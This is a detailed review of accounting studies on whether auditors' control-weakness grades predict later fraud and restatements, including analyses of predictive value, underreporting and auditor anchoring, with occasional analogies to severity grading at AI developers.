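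The gap was in practice much longer than a week, with a minimum of 40 days and a median of 464, so few auditors can have known what was coming. An earlier restatement could still have prompted some of the grades. When the team added restatements from the previous year to their statistical model, the result barely changed. However, *On controlling for misstatement risk* uses a simulation to show that adjusting for earlier restatements can itself bias an estimate, which weakens this check.

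### How often fraud followed the top grade

The counts in the draft are enough to fill in the kind of table that an earlier section illustrated with invented numbers.

| Company-years | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
| No material weakness | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 |
| Total | 225 | 13,868 | 14,093 |

Fraud followed 225 of the 14,093 company-years, a base rate of 1.6%. Among the 1,488 company-years with a material weakness, the top grade, fraud followed 36. That is a positive predictive value of 2.4%, compared with a fraud rate of 1.5% for company-years without the top grade. The sensitivity was 16%, because 36 of the 225 company-years that preceded a fraud had the top grade. If the grades had been unrelated to fraud, about 24 would have had it, so auditors did better than chance, but not by much.

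Fraud is so rare that even perfect grading with the same number of top grades would have raised the positive predictive value to only 15%. The low sensitivity is a more serious failing, because 84% of the company-years that preceded a revealed fraud had a clean opinion.

The raw comparison probably understates the relationship, because companies with material weaknesses tend to be small, while large companies were more likely to face a fraud case. Donelson and colleagues adjusted for this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They controlled for market value, recent losses, sales growth, mergers, bankruptcy risk and several other factors. After these adjustments, companies with a material weakness had a 1.24 percentage point higher chance of a revealed fraud, an increase equal to about 78% of the base rate. Their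 odds were about 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.9, so the relationship could be weak or strong.

The team also paired 1,406 company-years that had a material weakness with 1,406 that had none but looked about equally likely to have one. Fraud followed in 2.49% of those with a weakness and 0.92% of those without, a ratio of 2.7.

That ratio is probably too high, because Donelson and colleagues drew the comparison group only from companies that never had a material weakness between 2004 and 2007. Suppose a company had a clean opinion for 2005, a fraud came to light in 2006, and the auditor then gave the top grade for 2006. The later grade would exclude the company from the comparison group for 2005, even though the fraud followed a clean opinion. Excluding such companies makes clean opinions look safer than they were. The regression does not have this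 problem, so its estimate is more reliable.

Reports on the published article give slightly larger effects than the draft, but the conclusion is the same. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, fraud disclosures were 80% or 90% more common at companies with material weaknesses than among companies in general. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* explains that the figure depends on the method of measurement. Brooks's *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, an article from the university of two of the researchers, reports that 3% of companies with material weaknesses later faced fraud accusations.

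The press release also overstates, by a factor of more than three, how often a report of material weakness preceded a fraud. It gives the figure as 127 of about 1,500 reports, or 8.5%, but 127 is the number of frauds in the whole sample, including those at companies with clean opinions. The correct figure is 2.4%.

Another common figure, that 36 of the 127 frauds followed a material weakness, may count some frauds more than once, because the 36 appear to be company-years. In the matched comparison, 2.49% of 1,406 company-years is 35, and one more case in the draft had no suitable match. A fraud that came to light in 2007 could follow material weaknesses in both 2004 and 2005 and be counted for each year. If each fraud is counted once, at the first opinion in its three-year window, the correlations in the draft imply that about a fifth followed a material weakness, rather than 28% (36 of 127).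 Both shares are well above the 10.6% of company-years that had a material weakness.

### Why a weakness might precede fraud

Donelson and colleagues tested three explanations. First, a weakness may give managers a specific opportunity. If nobody checks the inventory records, a manager can invent inventory. Second, some weaknesses may give a general opportunity. A company with too few trained accountants may miss false entries anywhere in its books. Third, a weakness may reflect management's character. Executives who tolerate poor controls may also be willing to commit fraud, even if the weakness does not help them do it.

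The team tested whether managers had exploited specific weak controls by looking at 27 cases in which a company had the top severity grade while a fraud was already under way. In only five did the auditor report a weakness in the area where the fraud took place. Most accounting frauds involve revenue, yet weaknesses in revenue controls did not predict fraud, while other weaknesses did. Managers do not seem to have looked for a broken control and committed fraud there.

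To test the general explanation, the team separated entity-level weaknesses from process-level ones, which affect a single account or procedure. At an AI developer, a filter that misses one type of dangerous request would be a process-level weakness, and a shortage of people qualified to investigate monitoring alerts would be an entity-level one. The sample had 917 company-years with an entity-level weakness and 571 with only process-level weaknesses. The odds of fraud already under way were about 2.4 times as high when a company had an entity-level weakness. Process-level weaknesses alone had no detectable effect. The entity-level result held after the team removed the five cases in which the weakness and the fraud were in the same area.

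If character explained the association, material weaknesses should also predict frauds that the weakness could not have made easier. Donelson and colleagues tested this with accounting frauds that began after the graded year and with lawsuits over deception outside the accounts, such as hiding a regulator's investigation. Neither had a statistically significant relationship with the grade. They therefore favoured general opportunity as the explanation and concluded that entity-level weaknesses accounted for the whole association with unrevealed fraud.

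The evidence favours that explanation but is too weak to support "the whole association". The estimate for process-level weaknesses is compatible with anything from about a third of the normal odds to more than double. The entity-level and process-level estimates differ by about 1.8 standard errors if they are roughly independent, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The gap also disappears in the raw figures for all frauds revealed within three years. The draft does not give this breakdown, but its correlations make it possible to work it out. For two yes-or-no variables:

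cases with both = total × [a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))]

Here *a* is the share of company-years with the weakness, *b* is the share followed by fraud, and *r* is the correlation between them. For entity-level weaknesses, *a* is 6.5%, *b* is 1.6% and *r* is 0.017, which gives 22 company-years followed by fraud out of 917 (2.4%). The same calculation for process-level weaknesses gives 14 out of 571 (2.5%), and the two counts add up to the 36. These rates do not adjust for company size or anything else. But they suggest that the distinction between entity-level and process-level weaknesses matters for detecting a fraud in progress, and may not help much in predicting which companies will have a fraud revealed over the next three years.

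The test of management character is similarly inconclusive. Companies with material weaknesses had about 1.8 times the odds of a fraud already under way and about 1.4 times the odds of a fraud that began later, compared with companies without them. The second estimate is not significantly different from either no effect or the first estimate. A safer conclusion is that the study found good evidence of a link with current fraud but could not settle whether there is one with future fraud.

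In 748 of the 917 company-years in the entity-level category, the auditor reported a problem with the number, competence or training of the accounting staff. Only 33 had a weak internal audit department and only 17 a weak audit committee, so the study provides little evidence about either. When the team tested the types of weakness separately, only two showed even weak evidence of predicting fraud. One concerned foreign operations, subsidiaries and related parties, and the other ethics and compliance among staff. A weakness in ethics is close to a description of character, so the categories do not fully separate the explanations. Donelson and colleagues warn against reading much into these results because some types are rare and many occur together.

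Fraud could also cause the weakness, since an executive who is already falsifying accounts has a reason to keep the accounting department weak. The grade would still be a useful warning, but fixing the weakness might do little to stop the fraud.

### Whether the grade led investigators to the fraud

A bad public grade may lead people to discover more fraud at a company even if fraud is no more common among companies with that grade. Suppose 2% of companies are committing fraud, whatever their grade. If lawyers and regulators look harder at companies with a material weakness, they might uncover half of the frauds there and a quarter elsewhere. The recorded fraud rates would be 1% and 0.5%, so a material weakness would appear to double the risk. AI grades have the same problem, since a developer will probably test a model more thoroughly after a critical finding and so find more failures.

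Donelson and colleagues checked in three ways whether the grade itself had started the investigation or strengthened the case. First, they read the original legal complaint in each of the 36 cases. Lawyers would have had every reason to mention a grade that had done either, but only three complaints referred to the specific weakness, and the results held without those three. This is the most persuasive of the checks, though lawyers may leave out what first made them suspicious, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

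They then tested whether auditors had found the frauds by working harder after giving a bad grade. They measured extra effort by how far the next year's audit fees exceeded what the company's characteristics would predict. These excess fees had no detectable relationship with revealed fraud, and adding them to the model did not weaken the effect of the grade.

Finally, they looked for signs of fraud that did not depend on anyone discovering it. The F-score, which Dechow and colleagues developed in 2011, uses figures such as unusual accounting entries and sales growth to estimate how likely a company's accounts are to be misstated. In the matched pairs, the average F-score was 1.41 for companies with material weaknesses and 0.60 for the others. In the full regression, a material weakness raised the odds of an F-score in the top fifth by a modest amount, about 18%.

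The F-score is a poor substitute for hidden fraud in this sample because it did not significantly predict the frauds that came to light. Donelson and colleagues attribute this to its overlap with another variable, sales growth, but it was still not significant when they removed that variable. Unusual entries can also result from careless accounting rather than deceit. The F-score result therefore adds little to the evidence from the complaints. Greater scrutiny may explain part of the association, but to explain all of it, that scrutiny would have had to leave almost no trace in the legal record.

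### Errors, restatements and failed repairs

Fraud is the rarest of the failures that researchers have compared with the grades. Other studies compare the grades with restatements or with the quality of a company's accruals. An accrual records income or a cost before the cash changes hands, as when a company records a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Accruals are low quality if they match later cash flows poorly, which can result from mistakes as well as manipulation.

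The top grade, a material weakness, is more strongly related to restatements than to fraud. According to Donelson and colleagues, a 2010 working paper by Feng and Li found that companies with material weaknesses had more than twice the restatement rate of others, after excluding cases in which the restatement might have caused the grade. The paper did not separate fraud from error, so its result shows that the grade predicts inaccurate accounts in general.

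The evidence on accruals is less consistent. Doyle, Ge and McVay found in 2007 that companies with material weaknesses had lower-quality accruals, and that company-level weaknesses were responsible. But the relationship held only for weaknesses disclosed under section 302, where managers report on their own controls. *Do Both SOX 404 and AS5 Reduce ICFR-Disclosure Errors?* (Chiu and Chou, 2018) reports that the 2007 study found no relationship under section 404. Auditors who had to sign an opinion may have become cautious and given the top grade to many weaknesses that never led to an error.

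The top grade seems to be a sign of both incompetence and dishonesty. In 2008, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found a link between low accrual quality and weaknesses reported under section 404, and concluded that it came mainly from unintentional errors. That result could reasonably be read to mean that the top grade identified incompetent companies and not dishonest ones. Donelson and colleagues tested this by adding accrual quality to their model, and the grade still predicted fraud.

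*The Persistence in the Association between Section 404 Material Weaknesses* (Myllymäki, 2014) found that companies remained more likely to misstate their accounts for two years after they last reported a material weakness. Many of the later errors were unrelated to the type of weakness reported. Myllymäki concluded that the companies' problems had been wider than anyone had acknowledged. This fits the evidence that fraud seldom occurs in the account the auditor criticised.

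Reported repairs were not a reliable sign of safety either. Imdieke (2016), in *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, found that companies later restated their accounts for 18.5% of the company-years in which they had reported a repair. In the fraud study, 18 of the 35 matched cases with a material weakness had received a clean opinion before the fraud came to light. Three had a repeated weakness, and 14 had no further opinion before then. Some managers may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor. Even a real repair would not correct false accounts already published.

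An analyst who used only the latest grade would record those 18 cases as frauds without a warning, because a clean opinion followed each material weakness. Keeping the original grade and recording the repair separately avoids that mistake.

Problems outside the accounts may also be useful warnings. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2016), in *Is operational control risk informative of undetected financial*, found that weaknesses in operational controls tended to precede weaknesses in financial controls, restatements and critical letters from the SEC. A narrow grading system would leave out operational weaknesses because they seem to be another department's responsibility.

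### Later years and the middle grade

The fraud study covers the first years of compulsory grading, when the top grade was unusually common. Auditors gave it in 16.5% of the sample's opinions for fiscal 2004 and 7.3% for fiscal 2007. According to Compliance Week, 3.5% of annual filings contained an adverse auditor's opinion in 2010. That share was 6.7% in 2016 and 4.9% in 2017.

The meaning of the grade also changed. About 70% of the opinions in the study were for fiscal years before 2007, when the PCAOB replaced its original auditing standard with one that required less detailed testing. Chiu and Chou examined the effect by treating a restatement as a sign that the company's controls had been weak. Under the new standard, there were fewer false alarms, because companies that never restated were less likely to report ineffective controls, but more misses, because companies that did restate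 were more likely to have called their controls effective. The newer grade, which auditors give less often, may therefore have a higher positive predictive value and a lower sensitivity than the one Donelson and colleagues studied.

In *Financial statement fraud litigation, material weaknesses, and board characteristics*, a separate team, Manry, Huang and Yan (2023), also found that companies reporting a material weakness were more likely to face a lawsuit or enforcement case over fraud afterwards. Entity-level weaknesses had a stronger effect than account-level ones, and the effect grew when directors also sat on many other boards. Because the outcome is again litigation, the study does not show how much of the association comes from closer scrutiny.

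Published research on US companies does not seem to have settled whether the middle grade, significant deficiency, predicts fraud, because outsiders rarely see it. If it does, some of the 189 company-years in which fraud followed a clean opinion may have had a significant deficiency, a private warning that is missing from the table.

*Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, uses the PCAOB's private data on material weaknesses and less severe deficiencies to study why auditors fail to report material weaknesses. A researcher with the same access could instead follow companies in all three grades and compare their later rates of fraud. Until someone does, the accounting evidence supports only a distinction between material weaknesses and everything else, not the finer steps in a five-level AI scale.

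## Studies that start from failures and look back for the grade

Researchers can also start with companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong and look up the grades those companies had received beforehand. This measures sensitivity directly and takes far fewer cases than following thousands of companies until a rare event occurs. An AI developer could do the same after a serious failure by searching its records for earlier findings about the same model or safeguard.

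### Weaknesses that existed but went unreported

When a company reports effective controls, outsiders cannot tell whether it has missed or hidden a weakness. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that had restated their accounts because of errors that could be linked to a control weakness. They then read the control reports that the companies had published with the original, faulty accounts. Every company had a weakness at the time, so any report that called the controls effective was wrong.

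Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness, and that this share fell over time. At the other companies, managers and auditors had called the controls effective. This result gave some support to the SEC's earlier concern that companies were reporting fewer weaknesses without having better controls.

The percentage depends on which failures a researcher counts. In a later study, Rice, Weber and Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them (20%) had reported a material weakness before announcing the restatement. Another 314 disclosed one only afterwards, and the remaining 211 did neither. Among the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness, the share that did so before the restatement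 was 30%, close to the earlier 32.4%. Some of the 211 may have had reasonable controls that missed an unusual error, and others may have had a weakness they never admitted.

Auditors may not have been able to see some of the weaknesses that existed. Rice and Weber knew where to look because an error had come to light, while the auditor had to find the same flaw among all the company's controls. The 32.4% therefore describes how well the whole grading system worked, and does not mean that two thirds of the graders were careless or dishonest.

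### Failing to find a weakness and failing to report it

A weakness gets the top grade only if someone finds it and then reports it as material:

share reported = share detected × share of detected weaknesses that are reported

A reporting rate of 32.4% could mean that auditors and managers found 36% of the weaknesses and reported 90% of those, in which case better testing would help. It could equally mean that they found 90% and reported 36% of those, in which case more independent graders would help.

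Rice and Weber ran separate analyses to distinguish factors that affect detection from factors that affect disclosure. The table lists the factors they linked to reporting. The last column lists plausible reasons, which their overall result does not establish.

| Company's situation | Likelihood of reporting an existing weakness | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside capital | Lower | Disclosure: a bad grade could put off investors and lenders |
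| Pays its auditor more for other services | Lower | Disclosure: the auditor has more income to lose |
| Is large | Lower | Either: its controls are complex, and it has more bargaining power |
| Uses one of the largest audit firms | Lower | Unclear |
| Is in poor financial health | Higher | Either: the auditor looks harder and fears blame |
| Has had earlier restatements or control problems | Higher | Detection: the auditor knows where to look |
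| Receives more audit work | Higher | Detection: more testing finds more flaws |
| Has a new auditor or new managers | Higher | Either: they look afresh and have no past verdict to defend |

The link between disclosure and the need for outside capital is the best evidence that incentives affect disclosure, since planning a share sale does not make a broken control harder to find. This evidence is not conclusive, because fast-growing companies often need capital and also have new systems that auditors know less well. Still, companies may have good reason to keep quiet, since the American Accounting Association reports that those that had warned investors were penalised more after a restatement than those that had not.

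There is also direct evidence that auditors fail to detect some weaknesses. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, used the PCAOB's private records to study weaknesses that went unreported before restatements. They found that a significant and overlooked reason was that auditors had failed to identify the relevant controls to evaluate. A weakness missed in this way goes unreported without any negotiation over its grade.

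The effect of company size is doubtful. Janssen's master's thesis, *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (2018), repeated the analysis over a longer period. Most factors had the same effect as before, but larger companies were now more likely to report a weakness, and this held for several measures of size.

### Grades given after the failure

Companies were much more likely to report a material weakness once they knew their accounts were wrong. Scholz, in *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, examined restatements announced from 2005 to 2012 by companies whose auditors also reported on their controls. She included only serious restatements, in which a company corrects annual accounts that it has told investors to stop relying on. The latest control report disclosed a material weakness in 22% of cases when it came out before the restatement and in 67% when it came out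 afterwards. The latter figure was 88% for restatements involving fraud and the same for those involving revenue.

An analyst who ignored the dates could therefore see that most frauds had the top grade and conclude that it was an excellent warning. The gap between early and late grades also widened, because the share of restatements with an advance warning fell from 29% in 2005 to 17% in 2009–2012, while the share with a top grade afterwards stayed between about 61% and 73% every year.

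About a third of the reports filed after a restatement still described the controls as effective. That description can be correct, because the report covers only the last day of the fiscal year. Scholz gives the example of a company that fixes a weakness late in one year and later discovers that the weakness had distorted several years of accounts. The repair may have led to the discovery.

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found no advance warnings at all. They wrote the report for COSO, a group of accounting organisations that publishes guidance on controls and fraud. They studied 347 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud, but most of the frauds took place before auditors had to grade controls. Only 22 company-years of fraud had an auditor's opinion:

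- In ten, the auditor called the controls effective.
- In ten, the auditor gave an adverse opinion, but the company had already restated its accounts or amended its annual report.
- In two, the auditor first called the controls effective and changed the opinion after a restatement.

Beasley and colleagues concluded that adverse opinions "simply reflected already-detected misstatements", though they warned that the sample was very small. The auditor gave the original opinion before any correction in only 12 of the 22 company-years. Their finding is compatible with the study by Donelson and colleagues, in which 16% of the company-years that preceded a revealed fraud had the top grade. If that were the true rate, 12 independent opinions would still include no warnings about 12% of the time. The COSO sample also leaves out frauds that took longer to uncover, because it contains only those that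 the SEC had acted on by the end of 2007, within about three years of the first auditor opinions.

Companies other than those two have also revised their control reports. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only in amended control reports with 344 other companies that had reported material weaknesses. A researcher who kept only the latest version of each report would count all 56 companies as having given a warning, even though their original reports disclosed no material weaknesses.

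### The same companies counted both ways

Forward-looking studies suggest that serious failures seldom follow a top grade, while studies that look back from failures suggest that a sizeable minority came after one. Readers can calculate both results for the same companies from Scholz's figures.

| Control report | Serious restatement followed | No serious restatement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 193 | 2,286 | 2,479 |
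| Effective controls | 668 | 30,205 | 30,873 |
| Total | 861 | 32,491 | 33,352 |

A serious restatement followed 193 of the 2,479 reports of a material weakness, the top grade, giving a positive predictive value of 7.8%. Of the 861 serious restatements, 193 had this warning, a sensitivity of 22%. Sensitivity was 2.9 times the positive predictive value because 7.4% of reports had the top grade but only 2.6% preceded a serious restatement. The fraud study had a sensitivity of 16% and a positive predictive value of only 2.4% because top grades outnumbered company-years followed by fraud by 6.6 to one.

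The fraud study's share is about a fifth when each fraud is counted only once, which is further from Rice and Weber's result than the original 28% (36 of 127). Across these larger studies, the share of failures with an advance warning ranges from about one in six to one in three. We should expect some variation because executives try to hide fraud, which makes it harder to catch than an honest error, and because Rice and Weber left out errors that they could not link to a control weakness.

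These percentages mean little until they are compared with how common the top grade is. In Scholz's data, 22% of the restatements had a warning, three times the 7.4% expected by chance. The raw gap was smaller for fraud, at 16% against 10.6%. Rice and Weber's 32.4% has no comparison group of its own, but it is about twice the 15.8% of auditor opinions that were adverse for fiscal 2004, according to Audit Analytics. Adverse opinions became less common after that.

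Over time, auditors gave advance warning of a smaller share of serious restatements, but a top grade became a stronger sign of trouble. In 2005, 29% of serious restatements had a warning, while about 16% of companies that did not restate had the top grade. By 2009–2012, the shares had fallen to 17% and between 3% and 5%. This fits Chiu and Chou's finding that the 2007 auditing standard led to fewer false alarms and more misses.

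A high rate of correct clean grades can be just as misleading. The Center for Audit Quality, an audit-industry group that funded Scholz's study, wrote in its foreword that managers and auditors had judged controls appropriately in "the overwhelming majority of cases". In the study, no serious restatement followed 97.8% of the reports of effective controls. But none followed 97.4% of all reports, so an auditor who called every company's controls effective without checking would have been right almost as often.

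A change of auditor, which is much easier to observe, was nearly as strong a warning sign as the top grade. According to the PCAOB's *Data Points*, 29% of companies with serious restatements between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. This is 2.6 times the normal rate, compared with three times for the top grade in Scholz's data, though the comparison is rough because the companies and years differ. A new auditor may find errors that the old one missed, or a troubled company may be more likely to lose or replace its auditor. In the COSO study, 26% of fraud companies changed auditor just before or during the fraud, compared with 12% of similar companies without fraud.

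Researchers can learn more from a look-back study if they add a sample of cases that did not fail. Suppose they compared Scholz's 861 restatements with 861 randomly chosen reports that no serious restatement followed. About 61 of those reports would disclose a material weakness, the top grade. The odds of having had that grade would then be about 3.8 times as high for the companies that restated, which matches the full table. The researchers would read about 1,700 reports instead of 33,000. The method would suit AI developers, who have few serious failures to study, as long as they keep the original dated grades for findings that no serious failure followed.

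### Newer figures and smaller companies

A more recent study by the Center for Audit Quality covered restatements announced from 2013 to 2022. About 70% of restating companies had apparently claimed effective controls. The share was 55% for serious restatements and 80% for lesser ones. These figures come from a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*, which has "ineffective" where I give "effective". That wording would suggest better warnings, but it is probably a slip, since it would mean that companies with lesser errors had reported weaknesses more often than those with serious ones.

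On that reading, up to 45% of serious restatements had a warning, about twice Scholz's 22%. The newer figures are probably higher because they include small companies whose managers grade their own controls. These companies report weaknesses so often that many of their failures would follow one by chance. Scholz found that among companies without an auditor's opinion, 41% of serious restatements followed a reported weakness, but chance alone would have produced 31%. The managers' grades therefore had higher sensitivity than the auditors' grades but were much worse at separating companies that would restate from those that would not.

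The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit in Action* reaches a similar conclusion about the newer period. It reports that companies with material weaknesses restated their financial statements more often than others, but that disclosing a weakness did not usually predict a restatement.

### Weaknesses that never led to a restatement

Studies that start from restatements leave out every weakness that did not lead to one. Janssen tried to fill part of this gap by studying companies that reported a weakness and never restated, and found that much the same factors affected their reporting. But he could not study companies that had a weakness, did not report it and never restated, because from the outside they look the same as companies with sound controls.

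This omission could bias the 32.4% in either direction. If reporting a weakness leads to repairs and closer checks, some companies that reported one will have avoided a restatement and so be missing from the sample. The true reporting rate would then be higher than 32.4%. But companies that hide a weakness may also hide the resulting error, and leaving them out would make the true rate lower than the sample suggests.

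Rice and Weber warn that their result for large audit firms is especially uncertain, because auditors affect whether a company has to restate. Suppose a large audit firm and a small one each have 100 clients with a serious weakness, and each weakness will cause a restatement unless the auditor catches the error before the accounts come out. The large firm reports 60 of the weaknesses and prevents a restatement in 50 of those cases. Its other 50 clients restate, and only ten of them (20%) had a warning. The small firm reports 40 weaknesses and prevents a restatement in ten of those cases. Its other 90 clients restate, and 30 of them (33%) had a warning. The large firm looks worse in a study of restatements, although it reported more weaknesses and prevented five times as many restatements.

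## Audit records, experiments and one enforcement case on how grades are set

Restatement studies can show that a company had an unreported weakness, but they rarely show who noticed it first or what grade that person wanted to give it. Auditors' private files, experiments with working auditors and one unusually detailed enforcement case provide better evidence on this. Typically, a manager or an auditor finds a flaw, the managers propose a grade, and the auditor accepts or changes it. The company may also repair the flaw before year-end.

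A serious flaw can get a low grade for at least three reasons. Competent graders may honestly disagree about the same evidence. A grader may see someone else's grade first and stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or someone may push for a lower grade to avoid the consequences of a higher one, which is strategic downgrading. Each cause should produce a different pattern.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test that would isolate it |
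|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Graders differ in both directions | Graders with no stake grade the same evidence separately |
| Anchoring | The final grade moves towards the first one, whether that was high or low | Half the graders do not see the first grade |
| Strategic downgrading | Grades are lower where a higher one would be costly, especially at the border with material weakness | The evidence stays the same, but the cost of a high grade changes |

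Honest disagreement is most likely over the chance that a company's controls will miss an error. Gooden-Sanderson (2014), in *The internal audit function as an auditor persuasion tactic*, points out that accountants have much more practice at judging whether an error would be large enough to matter than at judging how likely it is. They usually judge size by comparing the error with the company's income, and earlier research found that audit firms do this consistently. Accountants have no common method for judging likelihood, and they interpret phrases such as "reasonable possibility" differently.

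### Evidence from auditors' private files

Bedard and Graham (2011) obtained several audit firms' private records of 3,990 control deficiencies, a term that here includes all three grades. Auditors had found about three quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not repaired, although managers also have to test their own controls and often do so first.

When managers did find a problem, they often graded it lower than the auditor eventually did. *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Brown, 2013) reports that this happened with 13.6% of the problems managers had found. The share was 64.8% for problems that ended up as significant deficiencies, the middle grade, and 71.4% for material weaknesses. The overall figure is lower because most problems ended up in the lowest grade, and managers could not have graded those lower. If all three percentages describe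 problems that managers found, about a fifth of those problems ended up in the upper two grades.

If nobody had checked the managers' grades, fewer than a third of these material weaknesses would have received the top grade. An AI developer that grades its own findings without an outside auditor has only grades like the ones the managers first gave.

These percentages count only upgrades, because any problem that ends up in the top grade must have started there or lower, so they do not by themselves prove that managers were lenient. Suppose managers find 1,000 problems, and combine the upper two grades into one called "serious". The auditors call 200 problems serious, including 136 that the managers had called minor, which is close to the real proportions. If the auditors also downgraded 136 problems that the managers had called serious, the two groups would have disagreed equally in both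 directions. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be only 0.15, about half that of MIT's two reviewers of AI incidents. If the auditors downgraded none, kappa would be 0.43. A kappa as low as 0.15 seems unlikely when managers and auditors can discuss the same evidence, so managers probably did favour low grades.

The managers may have had innocent reasons for their lower grades. Managers often grade a problem before the auditor has found related flaws that together amount to a material weakness. Brown considers the pattern consistent with managers' motive to avoid severe grades, which is fair, but we can't infer motives from the percentages. We also can't tell from them whether the managers' grades anchored the auditors' grades. If they did, the auditors' final grades were also too low, and the managers were even more lenient than the percentages suggest.

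In a companion study, the same researchers found that companies repaired about a quarter of detected deficiencies before year-end, so these never became public. The finding that auditors discovered three quarters of the deficiencies covers only the unrepaired ones, so managers may be better at finding problems than it suggests. If 100 deficiencies were detected and 25 were repaired, auditors would have found about 56 of the remaining 75. If managers had found all 25 of the repaired ones, the auditors' share of the total would be 56%.

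Bedard and Graham also found that severe grades were less likely at companies with better controls overall. Mazza and Azzali (2014), in *The Severity of Internal Controls Deficiencies*, found the same in private records of 13,410 deficiencies at Italian listed companies. They also found that flaws in controls over revenue tended to get higher grades, and the most common types of flaw lower ones. Graders may come to see common flaws as normal, or minor flaws may be more common because companies tolerate them for longer.

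The Italian companies had less reason to deliberately grade flaws too low, because the law did not require them to publish the flaws. But the law also did not require outside auditors to certify the controls, so there was no second grade for each flaw. The Italian records therefore show which flaws managers considered serious, but not whether managers graded them too low.

### Seeing another grade first

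Experiments can separate anchoring from the other two causes, because the researcher decides what each auditor sees. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) tested whether managers' grades affected those of senior auditors, who usually make the first assessment. Brown reports that the managers' grades directly influenced the auditors' preliminary grades. Mazza and Azzali note that this influence is especially troubling when managers favour a low grade.

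Managers know their company well, so auditors can reasonably give their grades some weight. The influence becomes a bias when auditors give those grades more weight than they deserve. In the private files, managers had initially undergraded most of the problems that became material weaknesses, so their low grades deserved little weight in the most serious cases.

Auditors also anchor on grades that no client has proposed. *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* describes how audit firms commonly fill in this year's forms with last year's evidence and risk ratings. The paper cites a 2018 study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter, who found that auditors were more likely to keep the old rating when the form already contained it than when they had to look it up in a separate file. They did so even when the risk had changed.

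These were ratings of risk rather than grades of control flaws, but they help distinguish the causes. An old rating can persist even when nobody is protecting a client, and an auditor who anchors on a high rating will keep it too high. Anchoring lowers grades only if the first grade is low. In an audit, the first grade often comes from the people with the most to lose from a high one, so a manager can strategically downgrade a problem and rely on an honest auditor to anchor on the lower grade.

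### Conceding, denying and promising

Managers also explain their grades, and the explanation can matter as much as the grade. Wolfe, Mauldin and Diaz (2009) compared two responses a manager might give when an auditor finds that a control has failed: admitting the failure (a concession) or arguing that the exceptions were beyond the company's control (a denial).

Brown reports that, for computerised controls, auditors who heard managers concede a problem graded it as less severe and considered the explanation more adequate than auditors who heard a denial. The researchers found no difference for manual controls. A concession does not change how likely the broken control was to miss an error. Managers who admit a failure may be more likely to fix it, but that would justify a lower grade for manual controls too. The auditors seem to have blamed managers less when a computer was involved, and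 to have let blame affect the grade.

Wolfe and Mauldin (2011) similarly found that auditors judged a failure about twice as severe when managers had promised to carry out a check but had not done it as when managers had misunderstood how the check worked. The difference disappeared if the managers offered to perform the check again, even though the auditors had discovered the problem after the fiscal year ended and the offer could not fix the check for the year they were grading.

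Kaplan and colleagues (2008) found that managers' favourable accounts of their own controls persuaded less experienced auditors more than experienced ones. Yet audit firms usually leave preliminary grading to staff with only a few years' experience.

Brown tested whether an unrelated conversation could change how easily managers persuade an auditor. The 83 participants were auditors with an average of about three and a half years' experience. Each began with an imaginary planning call in which the partner leading the audit asked for opinions on working arrangements. Half received proposals they were likely to support, such as not having to work every weekend if the job could still be finished on time. The others received the opposite proposals. All of them wrote down their reasons, so the first group practised agreeing and the second practised objecting.

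The auditors then read a conversation with the client's financial controller about unreviewed changes to sales contracts. The problem was on the border between the lowest and middle grades in one version, and between the middle grade and material weakness in the other. The controller always argued for the lower of the two grades. The auditors then graded the problem from 0 to 100, where 50 was clearly a significant deficiency and 100 clearly a material weakness.

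Auditors who had practised agreeing gave lower severity scores and considered the controller's explanation more adequate. The effect was clear for the less serious problem and minimal for the more serious one. Brown concludes that auditors are naturally more sceptical when a material weakness is possible. That would be reassuring for the public grade, but the experiment split 83 auditors into four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even a bias limited to less serious problems matters, because an auditor who calls a significant deficiency an ordinary one no longer has to report it to the audit committee.

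Brown assigned the conversations at random, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the result. Strategy cannot explain it either, because the auditors had no real client to please. But every auditor saw the controller's grade, so the experiment cannot measure how much that grade anchored their judgments.

### When a small error is reassuring

Auditors are supposed to grade a flaw by the error it could cause, but they often know of an error that has already occurred. Keyser, Jackson and Prawitt tested how such an error affects the grade. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Jackson works, they kept the possible error the same size and varied the size of the error the auditor had detected. The smaller the detected error, the less likely auditors were to grade the flaw correctly. Auditors who had no information about an error were better at recognising a material weakness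 than those who knew of a trivial error.

Brown describes an experiment by Asare, Majoor and Wright (2011) that seems to contradict this. The auditors in it gave higher grades when a flaw had led to small errors than when nobody had detected any. The two results are compatible if auditors treat having no information differently from having looked and found nothing. They may be most reassured by a search that finds no errors, somewhat less by a trivial error, and least by having no information. If so, they will probably grade a flaw too low when it has not yet caused damage, which may be when a warning would be most useful.

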